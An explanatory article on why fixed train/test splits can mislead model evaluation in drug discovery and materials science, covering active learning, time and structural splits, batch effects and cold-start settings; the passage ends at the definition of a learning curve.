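# Why fixed train/test splits can mislead evaluation when labels are expensive and data arrives in batches

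## What a fixed split measures and what it assumes

A train/test split divides a dataset into one part for fitting a machine-learning model and another for testing how well the model predicts items it has not seen. A *fixed split* is made once and kept unchanged, on a finished dataset in which every item already has its answer. This is the usual way to evaluate a predictive model. In drug discovery and materials science, however, each answer requires an experiment or a long calculation, projects start with few answers or none, and researchers use early results to choose the next experiments. Researchers in these fields still report fixed-split scores. How far such a score can guide a project depends on what it estimates and what assumptions the estimate requires.

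### A project with 400 assays

Suppose a small team is looking for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme. A supplier's catalogue offers 20,000 candidates, and the team can pay for 400 assays. An assay is a laboratory test of how strongly one compound acts on the enzyme, and its result is the compound's *label*. The candidates without labels make up the *pool*. The 400 assays are the *label budget*, which must cover both training (fitting a model to labels) and testing (comparing the model's predictions with labels not used in training). The laboratory runs 40 compounds at a time, so the labels arrive in ten *batches*.

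Real projects can be nearly this small. *Back to the Future of Lead Optimization* (Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sanofi project on the clotting enzyme factor Xa. Its records cover 1,015 molecules, with three measured properties, dated from July 2001 to September 2007, or about fourteen molecules a month.

Suppose first that the team ignores the batches. It picks 400 compounds from the catalogue at random, measures them all, and randomly assigns 320 to training and 80 to testing. This is a *random split*. The model predicts strength on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference. Its predictions for the 80 test compounds are off by 0.48 units on average.

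### Risk and the test-set estimate

The 0.48 is an estimate of the model's *risk*, its expected error over the population of items it is meant for. Write $X$ for the description of a compound, $Y$ for its label, and $P$ for the distribution of such pairs in the population. A loss function $\ell$ turns a prediction and a label into a penalty, here the absolute difference between them. The risk of a model $f$ is then

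$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The team cannot compute this, since it would need labels for the whole catalogue. It can compute the average loss on $n$ test items:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The argument that links the two is short. Hold the model $f$ fixed. If chance draws each test compound from $P$, then the expected loss on each one is $R(f)$, by definition. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so

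$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(f)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f) = R(f).$$

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The estimate from a single sample of 80 compounds can still be too high or too low, but over many samples the errors average out to zero. If the compounds are drawn independently, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of compounds in the sample.

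That argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the test compounds had no part in training, which lets us hold $f$ fixed while the test set varies. Without this condition, a model that merely stores its training labels in a table could be tested on those same labels and score zero error, even though it cannot predict any others. The second is that the test compounds come from $P$. If they come from another distribution $Q$, the same algebra shows that the test error is an unbiased estimate of the risk over $Q$ instead of the risk over $P$.

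Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three sufficient conditions: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one identical distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there are enough of them for the average to stabilize. They add that weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For example, some dependence between models and test data is tolerable, though it can widen the error bounds considerably. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, emphasize the choice of population. They define risk over the population on which people will use the model, and they consider a held-out score meaningful only if the held-out items reasonably represent that population.

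The result also depends on the size of the training set. The 0.48 comes from a model fitted on 320 labels. If the team refits on all 400, as is common, the model it uses will be untested and probably a little better. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a half-and-half split, where the tested model has seen only half of the data, so its error can look worse than the final model's. With 100,000 labels the difference is often too small to matter, but a project that grows from 40 labels to 400 is on the steep part of the learning curve, the graph of error against number of labels.

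### Two stated assumptions and an unstated one

So far the team has had 400 labels before it did any modelling. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021) object to that starting point in *A critical look at the current train/test split in machine learning*. They say the fixed split assumes that the dataset never changes, so that researchers can compare different algorithms on it, and that a complete set of labels is available. They think the second assumption fails in many practical problems, and their main example is drug discovery.

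They make three objections to the fixed split. First, a drug project usually faces a *cold start*, with very few labels or none, so there is little or nothing to split. Second, its labels are harder to get than those for images or text, by many orders of magnitude, they estimate, because each one needs a laboratory experiment. A team that used the conventional split would have to run many experiments before it had any guidance about which ones to run. Third, the fixed split treats modelling as a single round of training and scoring, whereas drug discovery alternates between prediction and experiment.

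The public datasets support the point about completeness. KIBA, a standard collection of drug–protein binding scores that Tan and colleagues use, has 2,111 drugs and 229 proteins, which make 483,419 possible pairs. Of these, 118,254 have a measured score. The benchmark is "complete" because it leaves out the other three quarters, which are the pairs a working chemist would be choosing among.

The second complaint is weaker than it looks because it confuses how to score a model with how to spend a labelling budget. Tan and colleagues treat using a fixed split as equivalent to buying labels at random. In their drug–protein experiment, guided purchases reached a target with fewer labels than random ones, which is evidence about how to buy labels but doesn't show whether a fixed split gives the wrong score. The team in the example could choose its training labels as cleverly as it liked and still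 set aside 80 random compounds for testing. It would have to pay for those labels, and 80 out of 400 is a lot, but the estimate would be sound for the catalogue as a whole. The complaint still has a point about relevance, because the published score describes a model with a large labelled dataset and no more labels to buy, and few projects are ever in that position.

A fixed-split score is useful as a forecast only if future items resemble past ones. Tan and colleagues do not list this further assumption, although they come close to it when they warn that a new batch may differ greatly from the earlier training data. Suppose that nine tenths of the catalogue belongs to chemical families the model handles well, with an average error of 0.4 units, and one tenth belongs to an unfamiliar family, with an average error of 1.2. The risk over the catalogue is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48, just as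 the team measured. If the team then orders a batch of which half comes from the unfamiliar family, the expected error on that batch is 0.8, even though the model has not changed and 0.48 was correct for the catalogue.

This happens in industrial data. *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) replayed nine past campaigns from three pharmaceutical companies, using an AI agent that designed molecules after seeing only a few early compounds from each campaign. Whether a campaign reached its objective depended on how accurate the predictive models were for the chemistry the agent proposed, and success fell once that chemistry moved outside the range the models could handle. In one series, the solubility target lay outside the range of the training data. Success meant a good predicted value, with no new assay to confirm it, so the replays can show where the predictors failed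 but not how the proposed molecules would have performed in the laboratory.

### The loop that a real project follows

A team that buys labels in batches and uses a model to help choose which examples to label is doing *active learning*. *Addressing the Cold-Start Problem for Personalized Combination Drug Screening* (2025) describes the standard setting as a large unlabelled pool and a limited labelling budget. Nair and Foppa (2026) write the procedure out as an algorithm in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*. With the drug project's numbers, the procedure is as follows.

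1. **Fit.** The team trains a model on whatever labels it has. After the first batch that means 40. The assumption of complete labels has already failed: a four-to-one split would leave 32 compounds for training and 8 for testing. Before the first batch there is no model at all, and the team has to choose compounds on other grounds. The combination-screening paper, for instance, groups drug combinations by the responses of earlier patients and picks a varied set from the groups.

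2. **Rank the pool.** The model predicts the strength of every unlabelled compound, and a *selection strategy* turns the predictions into a ranking. The strategy might favour compounds with high predicted strength, or compounds about which the model is most uncertain. From here on, the labelled set is no longer a chance draw from the catalogue. Nair and Foppa warn that the i.i.d. assumption is gone at this point, that the training set can drift away from the materials people care about, and that test scores can then overstate how well a model generalises. If the team later carves a test set out of its accumulated labels, it will measure error on the kind of compound its own models liked to pick. A test set drawn by lottery before the first round does not have this defect.

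3. **Buy a batch.** The top 40 compounds go to the laboratory, and their results move from the pool to the labelled set. Here the assumption of an unchanging dataset fails, on both sides of the ledger. The labelled set grows, and the pool loses precisely the compounds that ranked highest, so what remains is a different population from the one the team started with. In lead optimisation, the stage where chemists refine a promising compound, the candidates change as well, because the chemists design new molecules in response to each round of results.

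4. **Retrain.** A model fitted on 80 labels replaces the model fitted on 40. Any score the team had for the old model now describes something it will not use again. The team returns to the ranking step and continues until it hits its target or spends the last assay.

Labels already in the dataset can also change. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Kagy, Kayadelen and colleagues, 2019) describes a live project at Google in which people marked word boundaries in Thai sentences. Halfway through, a revision changed one or more labels in 40% of the sentences annotators had already finished, and the team switched to a different type of model at the same time. Assay results depend less on opinion than word boundaries do, but laboratories do change their protocols, which can change the results.

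The team could wait until the end to run an ordinary fixed split on its 400 labels, but by then it would have used all its assays and made every decision that the result might have informed.

### Why the fixed split became standard

People use fixed splits for such problems largely because they cost little. A fixed split needs one round of training and no new labels. Kagy and colleagues make the same point about tests of active learning, which researchers mostly run on old datasets by hiding the labels and then revealing them. They note that these tests have no annotation cost, run in parallel, and are easy for others to reproduce. A live test requires paying for new labels, and a team can usually afford only one.

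A fixed split also lets many groups compare methods on the same data. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the modern form of this practice to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded early artificial intelligence research that delivered little of what it promised, and the agency needed to know whether the field was making progress. It adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework, which combines a concrete prediction problem, public training data, and scoring on data that the contestants have not seen. A present-day benchmark consists of a learning problem, a standard dataset with its split, a metric and a public leaderboard. *Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021) presents a platform of curated datasets and leaderboards for drug discovery. It acknowledges that prevailing methods need abundant labels and that labelled examples are typically scarce in drug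 development.

A fixed dataset helps for this purpose. If every group collected its own labels, a difference between two published scores could come from the models or from the data, and nobody could separate the two effects.

There is also evidence that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely agrees with their ranking on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs in nearly every other way. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so these findings are more useful for choosing between methods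 than for estimating how large a project's errors will be. Because the evidence comes from image classification with plentiful labels, it does not establish that the best method at 100,000 labels is still the best at 40.

In the drug project, the 0.48 estimates the average error of one model fitted on 320 labels over one population, the supplier's catalogue.

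## Later batches differ from earlier ones

The supplier's catalogue stays the same while the team works through it, but in most drug projects chemists design new compounds after each round of results. *SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern "continuity of design". The chemists make a dozen variants of a compound that binds the enzyme well, and usually drop one that binds badly, along with the variants they had planned. After a few years they are measuring molecules that nobody would have thought of making at the start.

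Later batches differ in their labels as well as their structures. Teams design better compounds as they learn more about their target, so potency tends to rise from the earliest compounds to the latest. The rise isn't steady, because teams sometimes give up a little potency to improve another property.

A random split of the finished records hides this drift. It puts early and late compounds in both the training and test sets, so the two have similar mixes of structures and similar average potency. It also tends to separate close relatives. If a test compound has four near-identical variants elsewhere in the dataset, a four-to-one split gives each variant a one-in-five chance of also landing in the test set, so all four do so with a probability of about $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. In the other 99.8% of cases, the model has trained on at least one near-copy of the compound it has to predict. When the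 chemists start a new series, its first members will have no near-copies in the training data.

In the drug project, the random test set gives an unbiased estimate of risk over $P$, the distribution of everything measured so far. The next batch comes from a different distribution $Q$, and how much the two risks differ has to be measured.

### The Kubinyi paradox

Quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a compound's activity from its structure. *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models* (Kubinyi, 2004) examined whether the usual quality checks on such models predict their success on new compounds, using a well-known dataset of 31 compounds with 53 candidate variables. Kubinyi drew 21 compounds at random for training, fitted all 317,682 possible models with up to four variables, and used the best-fitting one to predict the other ten compounds. Kubinyi ran this procedure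 1,000 times.

About three quarters of the winning models scored above 0.6 in leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each training compound in turn and predicts it from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On the ten held-out compounds, only 6% scored above 0.5, and more than half did no better than guessing the average. Kubinyi had found in earlier work that cross-validation scores and held-out scores were unconnected, and by 2004 other chemists were calling this the Kubinyi paradox.

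Simm, Humbeck and colleagues (2021) state the paradox more strongly in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, saying that the models with the best cross-validation scores did worst on future compounds. They attribute this to many datasets containing only a few chemical series. The 31-compound experiment doesn't support that explanation, because Kubinyi picked the test compounds at random and no new series came in.

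The search through 317,682 models is a more likely cause. Kubinyi chose each winning model by its fit to all 21 training compounds before cross-validating it, so every left-out compound had already helped to select the variables. Baygin and colleagues produced a similar effect with random labels. They got 93.3% accuracy when they selected features on the whole dataset before cross-validating, but only 51.7%, close to chance, when they selected features within each training part.

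So part of the original paradox came from a procedural flaw unrelated to time. The concern about chemical series was still reasonable, and it led chemists to hold out whole classes of compounds. Others split their data by date.

### Time splits and structural splits

A *time split* trains a model on the items measured earlier and tests it on those measured later. Sheridan (2013) compared ways of choosing test compounds to see which gives a score closest to the model's score in prospective prediction. The score was $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in measured activity that the predictions account for. Random selection gave an $R^2$ that was too high, and leaving out whole classes of compounds gave one that was too low. The time split came closest, and Sheridan recommended using it in addition to random selection.

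In 2015, Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, split assay records from the drug company Merck by date. For each assay, they trained models on the first 75% of the compounds tested and used the remaining 25% to evaluate the models. They argued that this imitates how a company uses such models, because it wants predictions for compounds that have not yet been through the assay and may or may not have similar compounds in the training set. They warned that the two parts often have different distributions, while many learning methods assume the distributions are the same. They also noted that few academics could split data this way because public datasets almost never include the dates of testing.

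A *structural split* needs no dates. Simm and colleagues describe a common method, sphere exclusion clustering. The program makes a randomly chosen compound the centre of a cluster, then takes the remaining compounds one by one. Each compound joins an existing cluster if it is similar enough to the centre, and otherwise becomes a new centre. Finally, the program moves every compound to its nearest centre and assigns whole clusters to training or testing, which keeps most close relatives together. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods* (Mathai, Chen and Kirchmair, 2019) describes a variant that trains on the large clusters, about three quarters of the compounds, and tests on the small clusters and the compounds that fit in no cluster. This is meant to imitate how chemists move on to new types of structure.

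Simm and colleagues did not split the data by date because their model covers thousands of assays at ten companies, and many assays run for only a few years. Any single cut-off date would leave some assays with no training data and others with no test data.

Another drawback of a time split for a small project is that each dataset has only one time order. Landrum and colleagues could repeat their random splits with ten seeds, but they had only one time split for each project. For the team with 400 assays, the test set would be the last 80 compounds. These might belong to two or three chemical series, and the score would depend heavily on how those series happened to turn out.

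In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) split the history of each of 15 AstraZeneca assays into five consecutive periods of about equal size. They trained on the first one, two or three periods, tuned on the next, and tested on the one after that, which gave three tests per assay. Their smallest assay had 5,082 compounds, or about a thousand per period, whereas a project with 400 compounds would have 80 per period.

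### What changed in 138 Novartis projects

Landrum and colleagues assembled 138 datasets from finished or terminated projects at Novartis, a large collection of dated, real project data that most researchers lack. The datasets contained 157,885 different compounds in all, with 335 to 6,585 in each. The projects ran for 2.5 to 15 years. In each one, the researchers compared the earliest 80% of compounds with the latest 20%.

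They computed 418 properties for every compound and looked for those that moved in the same direction in project after project. They settled on four:

- A score for how hard the compound is to synthesise rose in 88% of the datasets.
- The number of atoms other than hydrogen rose in 75% of them. The typical increase was 9%, from a median of 31 atoms.
- The polar surface area, which reflects how much of the molecule is electrically polar, rose in 76%, typically by 14%.
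- The number of benzene rings relative to the size of the molecule fell in 81%, typically by 19%.

Later compounds tend to be bigger, more polar and harder to make. They are also more often active. In most projects, a larger share of late compounds than early ones passed the researchers' potency threshold, and the median increase was 11 percentage points.

Landrum and colleagues also measured how the compounds cluster. For a distance $t$, let $G(t)$ be the fraction of test compounds that have another test compound within $t$, and let $F'(t)$ be the fraction that have a training compound within $t$. After a random split, $F'$ summed over all distances is generally larger than $G$, because the training set is four times the size of the test set and so contains more possible near neighbours. After a time split, $G$ is larger, because late compounds form tight groups and are nearer to each other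 than to anything the project made earlier.

The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and scored them by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the structural split, they counted each compound's close relatives and tested on the 20% of compounds with the fewest.

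Random splits generally gave higher AUCs than the time split, and the structural split tended to give lower ones. This makes sense, because a compound drawn at random usually has more relatives in the training set than a newly designed compound would, while the structural test set consists of the most isolated molecules in the dataset. Chemists rarely make a batch that isolated, since they build on what has just worked.

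The pattern has exceptions. In some projects, both the random split and the structural split scored higher than the time split. This is unsurprising where the time-split AUC was close to chance, since almost any other test would score higher, but it also happened in projects where the time-split AUC was above 0.65 or 0.70. A structural split still mixes early and late compounds, so it can miss whatever else changed during the project. A team therefore can't assume that the true score lies between the random-split and structural-split scores. Landrum and colleagues found that the average of the two was closer to the time-split result than either one alone, but they dropped the idea because it has no statistical justification.

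### A simulated time split

The SIMPD ("simulated medicinal chemistry project data") algorithm takes a dataset without dates and searches for a split that resembles a time split. It begins with 500 rough splits, each made by clustering the compounds and moving random clusters into the test set until that set holds 20% of the data.

A genetic algorithm then improves these candidate divisions over 300 generations by combining pairs of them and occasionally swapping a tenth of the test set for training compounds. It evaluates every division against eight targets. Four are the typical property changes from the Novartis projects, such as 3.1 more non-hydrogen atoms in the median test compound than in the median training compound. Two set the share of active compounds in each part. The last two are clustering targets, which require the sum of $G$ to be above 70 and to exceed the sum of $F'$ by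 between 10 and 30.

No division meets all eight targets perfectly, so the algorithm ends with up to 500 compromises, none of which can improve on one target without getting worse on another. The final choice is the one with the best weighted score, which gives by far the most weight to the two clustering targets.

On the Novartis data, SIMPD splits came closer to the time-split AUC than random splits did, but they still tended to be too optimistic. The comparison also favored SIMPD somewhat, because Landrum and colleagues took the property targets from the same 138 projects and the shares of active compounds from each project's real time split, neither of which is available to someone with an undated dataset. For the 99 public datasets they released, they used the median increase of 11 points instead. AUCs on those datasets were generally lower with SIMPD splits than with random splits,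 as expected, but without dates nobody can check whether they are closer to the truth.

### Splitting public data by publication year

Public databases record the year a result was published, and some researchers use that year in place of the experiment date. *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (Almendra and Falcao, 2026) does this with 14 datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activities. Each dataset covers one protein, and together they hold 43,573 compounds. The task was to classify compounds as active or inactive.

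Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Count the true positives $TP$ (active compounds that the model calls active), the true negatives $TN$, the false positives $FP$ and the false negatives $FN$. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for a random one. Accuracy can mislead when most compounds are inactive, because a model that calls everything inactive will usually be right even though it scores 0 on the MCC.

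Almendra and Falcao made two training sets for each protein, one from a random 80% of the compounds and one from the earlier publication years. They tested the resulting models under five conditions. The table shows similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two compounds have the same structural fragments.

| Test compounds | Training compounds | Median similarity to nearest training compound | Mean MCC |
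|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | Random 80% | 0.750 | 0.72 |
| Random 20%, thinned by chance | Random 80% | 0.753 | 0.73 |
| Random 20%, close relatives removed | Random 80% | 0.465 | 0.48 |
| Latest years | Earlier years | 0.287 | 0.19 |
| Latest years, close relatives removed | Earlier years | 0.280 | 0.15 |

The filter that removes close relatives drops every test compound with a similarity of 0.60 or more to any training compound. For the cancer target EGFR, it cut the random test set from 2,382 compounds to 311, and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.48. In the thinned condition, Almendra and Falcao removed the same number of test compounds at random and got 0.73. Since the model and the number of test compounds are the same in both cases, the loss must come from which compounds remain, not from how few there are.

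The change in class balance can also account for some of the drop. In the EGFR data, 45% of the thinned set is active but only 17% of the filtered set, and the MCC depends on that share. A classifier that is right on 90% of each class would score 0.80 on the thinned set and 0.71 on the filtered one. That difference of 0.09 is well short of the average drop of 0.24.

Models did much worse on the year split than on the random split. Cross-validation within the earlier years gave a mean MCC of 0.73, but the same models scored 0.19 on the later years. This should worry a project team most, because they would have seen only the first score beforehand. All four types of model that Almendra and Falcao tried, including a neural network, had similar drops. The gap didn't depend on any single protein either. When each one was left out in turn, the average difference between the random and year results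 stayed between 0.515 and 0.574.

Mean AUC, which measures how well the models rank active compounds above inactive ones and needs no cut-off between the two, fell from 0.934 to 0.698, still above the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The share of active compounds changed drastically in some datasets. For one receptor, it rose from 4% in the earlier years to 36% in the later years. Across the 14 proteins, however, the size of this change had no detectable relation to the loss in MCC.

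Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty alone doesn't explain the chronological loss, since removing close relatives lowered the score only to 0.48. Their similarity figures weaken this argument. Compounds from the latest years have a median similarity of 0.287 to their nearest training compound, against 0.465 for the filtered random set. This greater structural distance could explain a good part of the further fall to 0.19. It would also explain why filtering the latest years made so little difference, since few of those compounds had close relatives to remove. Separating the effects of time and structure would require comparing early and late test compounds at the same distance from the training set.

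An older study, *Beyond the hype* (Lenselink, ten Dijke and colleagues, 2017), found a smaller drop, to almost the same score. It trained several kinds of model on ChEMBL results published before 2013 and tested them on later ones. The average MCC was 0.49 with a random split and 0.18 with the split by year.

Landrum and colleagues object to any split by publication year. A time split is realistic when later compounds were designed from earlier ones, but the papers in ChEMBL come from many research groups, so that connection is often missing. Friesacher and colleagues add that the date of publication is not the date of the experiment. Almendra and Falcao accept that the year is only a proxy.

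The objection is strong for a team in the middle of a project. The team's next batch will consist largely of variants of compounds it has already measured, whereas a split by year tests whether a model trained on some laboratories' old papers can predict results in other laboratories' new ones. An MCC of 0.19 is probably too low an estimate for that team. It is more relevant to someone who trains a model on the public literature and applies it to a series that no one has published on. The direction of the effect is in little doubt, because it also appears in the Novartis projects, where the data are properly ordered.

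### Fifteen ways to split fifteen Merck datasets

How much a fixed split misleads also depends on how it is made. In *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026) used 15 of the Merck datasets released by Ma and colleagues, which range from about 2,100 to 49,800 compounds. They set aside the later quarter of each dataset to represent future data. They then split the earlier compounds into training and test sets in 15 different ways, trained a model on each training set, and scored it on both its own test set and the later compounds.

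Their main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the compounds in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the truth. The quantity of interest is the difference

$$\Delta = \rho_{\text{test part}} - \rho_{\text{later compounds}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the test part overestimated the model's performance. Because the same model produces both scores, the size of the training set can't explain the difference.

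The median estimates from all 15 methods were too optimistic, by about 0.02 to about 0.22. The Kennard-Stone methods did worst. They choose training compounds to cover the range of structures as evenly as possible, so the test compounds lie between the training compounds, where prediction is easiest. Two structural splits that sort the compounds into ten clusters and hold out whole clusters did best. Their test compounds were about as far from the training data as the later compounds were, or farther.

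The choice of split affected the performance estimates much more than the models' actual performance. On the later compounds, the models from the most and least optimistic methods differed by about 0.02 in rank correlation, while the amounts by which those methods overstated performance differed by 0.20.

This seems to favor structural splits, and Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira recommend holding out clusters by default. However, random splitting ranked in the middle of the methods they compared, and their statistical test could not distinguish it from the best or the worst. A median near zero also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a single project. Even with the two best methods, the estimate was off by more than 0.10 in 7 of the 15 datasets.

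There is also an apparent conflict with Sheridan and with Landrum and colleagues, who found structural splits too pessimistic. The reason is probably that the splits differ in difficulty. Ten clusters divide a dataset of thousands of compounds only coarsely, so the held-out clusters are unfamiliar but not extreme. Landrum and colleagues deliberately chose the most isolated compounds for their structural test set. Because structural splits vary widely in difficulty, a team that uses one should compare how far its test compounds and the compounds it plans to make are from the training data.

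Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira repeated the analysis with at most 150 compounds for training and testing, closer to the scale of the 400-assay project. The Kennard–Stone methods now overstated the rank correlation by 0.16 to 0.27, and one of the cluster methods understated it slightly, by 0.03. At this size, the test parts were also no longer a reliable guide to which model to use. Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira compared five types of model trained on about 120 compounds. With every splitting method, the model that scored best on the test part did worse on the later compounds, on average, than the best of the other four. The stable model rankings seen on large image collections do not seem to extend to projects this small.

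### Assays where a random split is defensible

Landrum and colleagues excluded assays that drug companies run as a routine service for all their projects, such as tests of solubility or toxicity, because they saw less need for a time split there. The compounds come from many teams and are more numerous and varied than those of any one project. One team may be moving towards larger molecules while another finishes and a third starts, so the overall mix changes slowly. According to Landrum and colleagues, such data don't have the pronounced trends of project assays, so a random split is a more reasonable model of what comes next.

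They make this claim about their field without giving measurements. Friesacher and colleagues provide some indirect support. Seven of their 15 assays belong to particular projects and eight are general, and they found that the size of the shift over time was clearly connected to the type of assay. They also found significant shifts in both structures and labels overall, so a company would do well to check its own records before relying on the exception.

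The exception also depends on who sends the compounds. A small firm with a single project may use the same solubility assay as a large company, but all its compounds come from that project and change as the project does. A random split of the large company's data is a fair test for that company's next thousand compounds but a poor one for the small firm's next forty.

### When the measurements change

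All the drift so far concerns which compounds a project makes. The laboratory can change as well. The distribution of structures and labels is a product of two parts,

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

New designs change $P(X)$, the mix of compounds. A new reagent or a revised procedure changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same compound gives a different result. Biologists call such systematic differences *batch effects*.

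Suppose the laboratory in the drug project switches reagents after the fifth round, and every later result comes out 0.3 units too high. Suppose also that the later rounds consist mostly of one new chemical series. A model trained on all the data will learn that this series is 0.3 units stronger than it is. A random split won't expose the mistake, because the test labels from those rounds are also 0.3 units too high. A time split after the fifth round would show a larger error, but the team couldn't tell whether the chemistry or the reagent was responsible.

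The clearest measurements of how batch effects affect cross-validation come from genetics, where the laboratory measures the model's inputs instead of its labels. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) took real gene activity data and randomly labelled each sample as coming from a patient or a healthy person. No gene truly differed between the two groups, so any classifier should be wrong half the time. They then added an artificial batch effect, as if two laboratories had processed the samples, and varied how closely the laboratories matched the groups.

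When each laboratory had equal numbers from both groups, cross-validation gave an almost unbiased estimate. As the overlap between group and laboratory grew, the estimate became more optimistic. When one laboratory had all the "patients" and the other all the "healthy people", the cross-validation error was 0%, but the same classifiers were wrong about 50% of the time on new samples without the batch effect, because they had learned to recognise the laboratory. In further simulations, where some genes did differ between the groups, cross-validation stayed accurate when the overlap was low and failed only when it was strong.

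Soneson and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard program for removing batch effects. It improved the classifiers when overlap was low and the groups genuinely differed. With strong overlap, it left much of the bias in place because it can't separate differences caused by the laboratory from those caused by the disease. With complete overlap, it made cross-validation underestimate accuracy instead of overestimating it. ComBat makes each gene's average activity equal in the two laboratories across the whole dataset. If a gene's activity is then slightly higher among the patients in the training part, it must be slightly lower among those in the test part, so the classifier gets many of them wrong.

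*Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) applied a batch correction to all its data before cross-validating and got an AUC of 0.995. Because this had leaked information from the test samples into training, the paper discarded the result and from then on fitted the correction on the training part alone. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a blood test with a clear batch effect from the hospital that took the sample. On 73 new samples from a single centre, its two classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54, barely above chance. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example of the same problem, in which accuracy was 93.0% when they mixed the medical centres in cross-validation and 76.7% when they held out one whole centre at a time, with individual centres ranging from 61.0% to 89.0%.

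A new batch does not always lower accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports a test on single cells from several donors and laboratories. Accuracy was 0.977 to 0.998 on donors the models had never seen, about the same as the 0.986 to 0.991 from a random split. A program trained to remove differences between donors and sites had already processed the inputs, and it evidently worked in this case.

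A team can find out whether a model works on new batches only by keeping some batches out of training. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than pooling old ones and splitting them at random. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for microscope images of cells, scores the same task at four levels of strictness, one of which rules out matches between images from the same experimental batch. Because compounds usually stay stable in storage, a team on a drug project can also remeasure a few early ones in each later round. Their structures have not changed, so a consistent difference between the old and new results must come from the laboratory.

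## Starting with few labels or none

The studies of time splits and structural splits all used completed records, whereas the team with 400 assays begins with no labels, a situation called a "cold start". Many drug-discovery papers use that term for a different problem, so their results are weak evidence about a project without labels.

### Two meanings of cold start

In the first sense of cold start, the project itself is new. *SUGFW+* (2026), which presents a method for choosing medical images to annotate, describes this as harder than ordinary active learning because there is no initial model to guide the choice. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) list it among the open challenges of their field in *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery*.

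In the second meaning, only the item is new. A model may have hundreds of thousands of labels but none that involve the drug or protein in question. In *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets*, Abou-Abbas, Mhanna and colleagues (2026) point out that a split can hold out drugs, proteins, later dates or whole source documents, and that each choice tests something different.

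*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a test for unseen drugs. The task is to predict whether two drugs interact when a patient takes both. The data come from DrugBank, a reference database, and contain 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 recorded interactions, so the average drug has about 595. A random split of these pairs would hide some of each drug's interactions but leave most of them in training, so a model could do well just by learning which drugs interact with almost everything.

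Liang and colleagues therefore split the drugs before they split the pairs. They randomly assign 1,520 drugs to a "seen" group and 380 to an "unseen" group. Training uses 90% of the recorded interactions between seen drugs, and three tests then use the same training set:

- Both drugs in the pair are seen, but their interaction was not in training.
- One drug is seen and the other is unseen, as when a doctor adds a new medicine to an established one.
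- Both drugs are unseen.

Each set also contains an equal number of pairs with no recorded interaction, which serve as negatives. Some of these may be real interactions that nobody has reported.

All nine methods did much worse on unseen drugs, with AUC falling by 0.15 to 0.44 from the first test to the third. MKG-FENN, a neural network that uses a database of biological relations, had the highest AUC on seen drugs, at 0.999, and the lowest when both drugs were unseen, at 0.563. Anyone who used scores on a random split of pairs to choose a method for new drugs would therefore have chosen the worst one. A small language model trained further on the task rose from seventh place to first, with AUCs of 0.916 and 0.764.

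This test still assumes a large labelled dataset. In the first of the three random repeats, training used 325,336 recorded interactions, or about 430 for each seen drug. Liang and colleagues set aside another 11,337 interactions between unseen drugs for validation, the step in which developers usually choose a model's settings. A team waiting for its first 40 assay results has no comparable data. A good score on the third test shows that a model can apply what it learned from many labelled drugs to new ones, but not how well it would learn from 40 labels.

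### The learning curve

For a new project, the more useful quantity is the error at each number of labels. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, define the learning curve as

$$C(n)=\mathbb{E}_{S_n\sim P}\big[R(A(S_n))\big].$$

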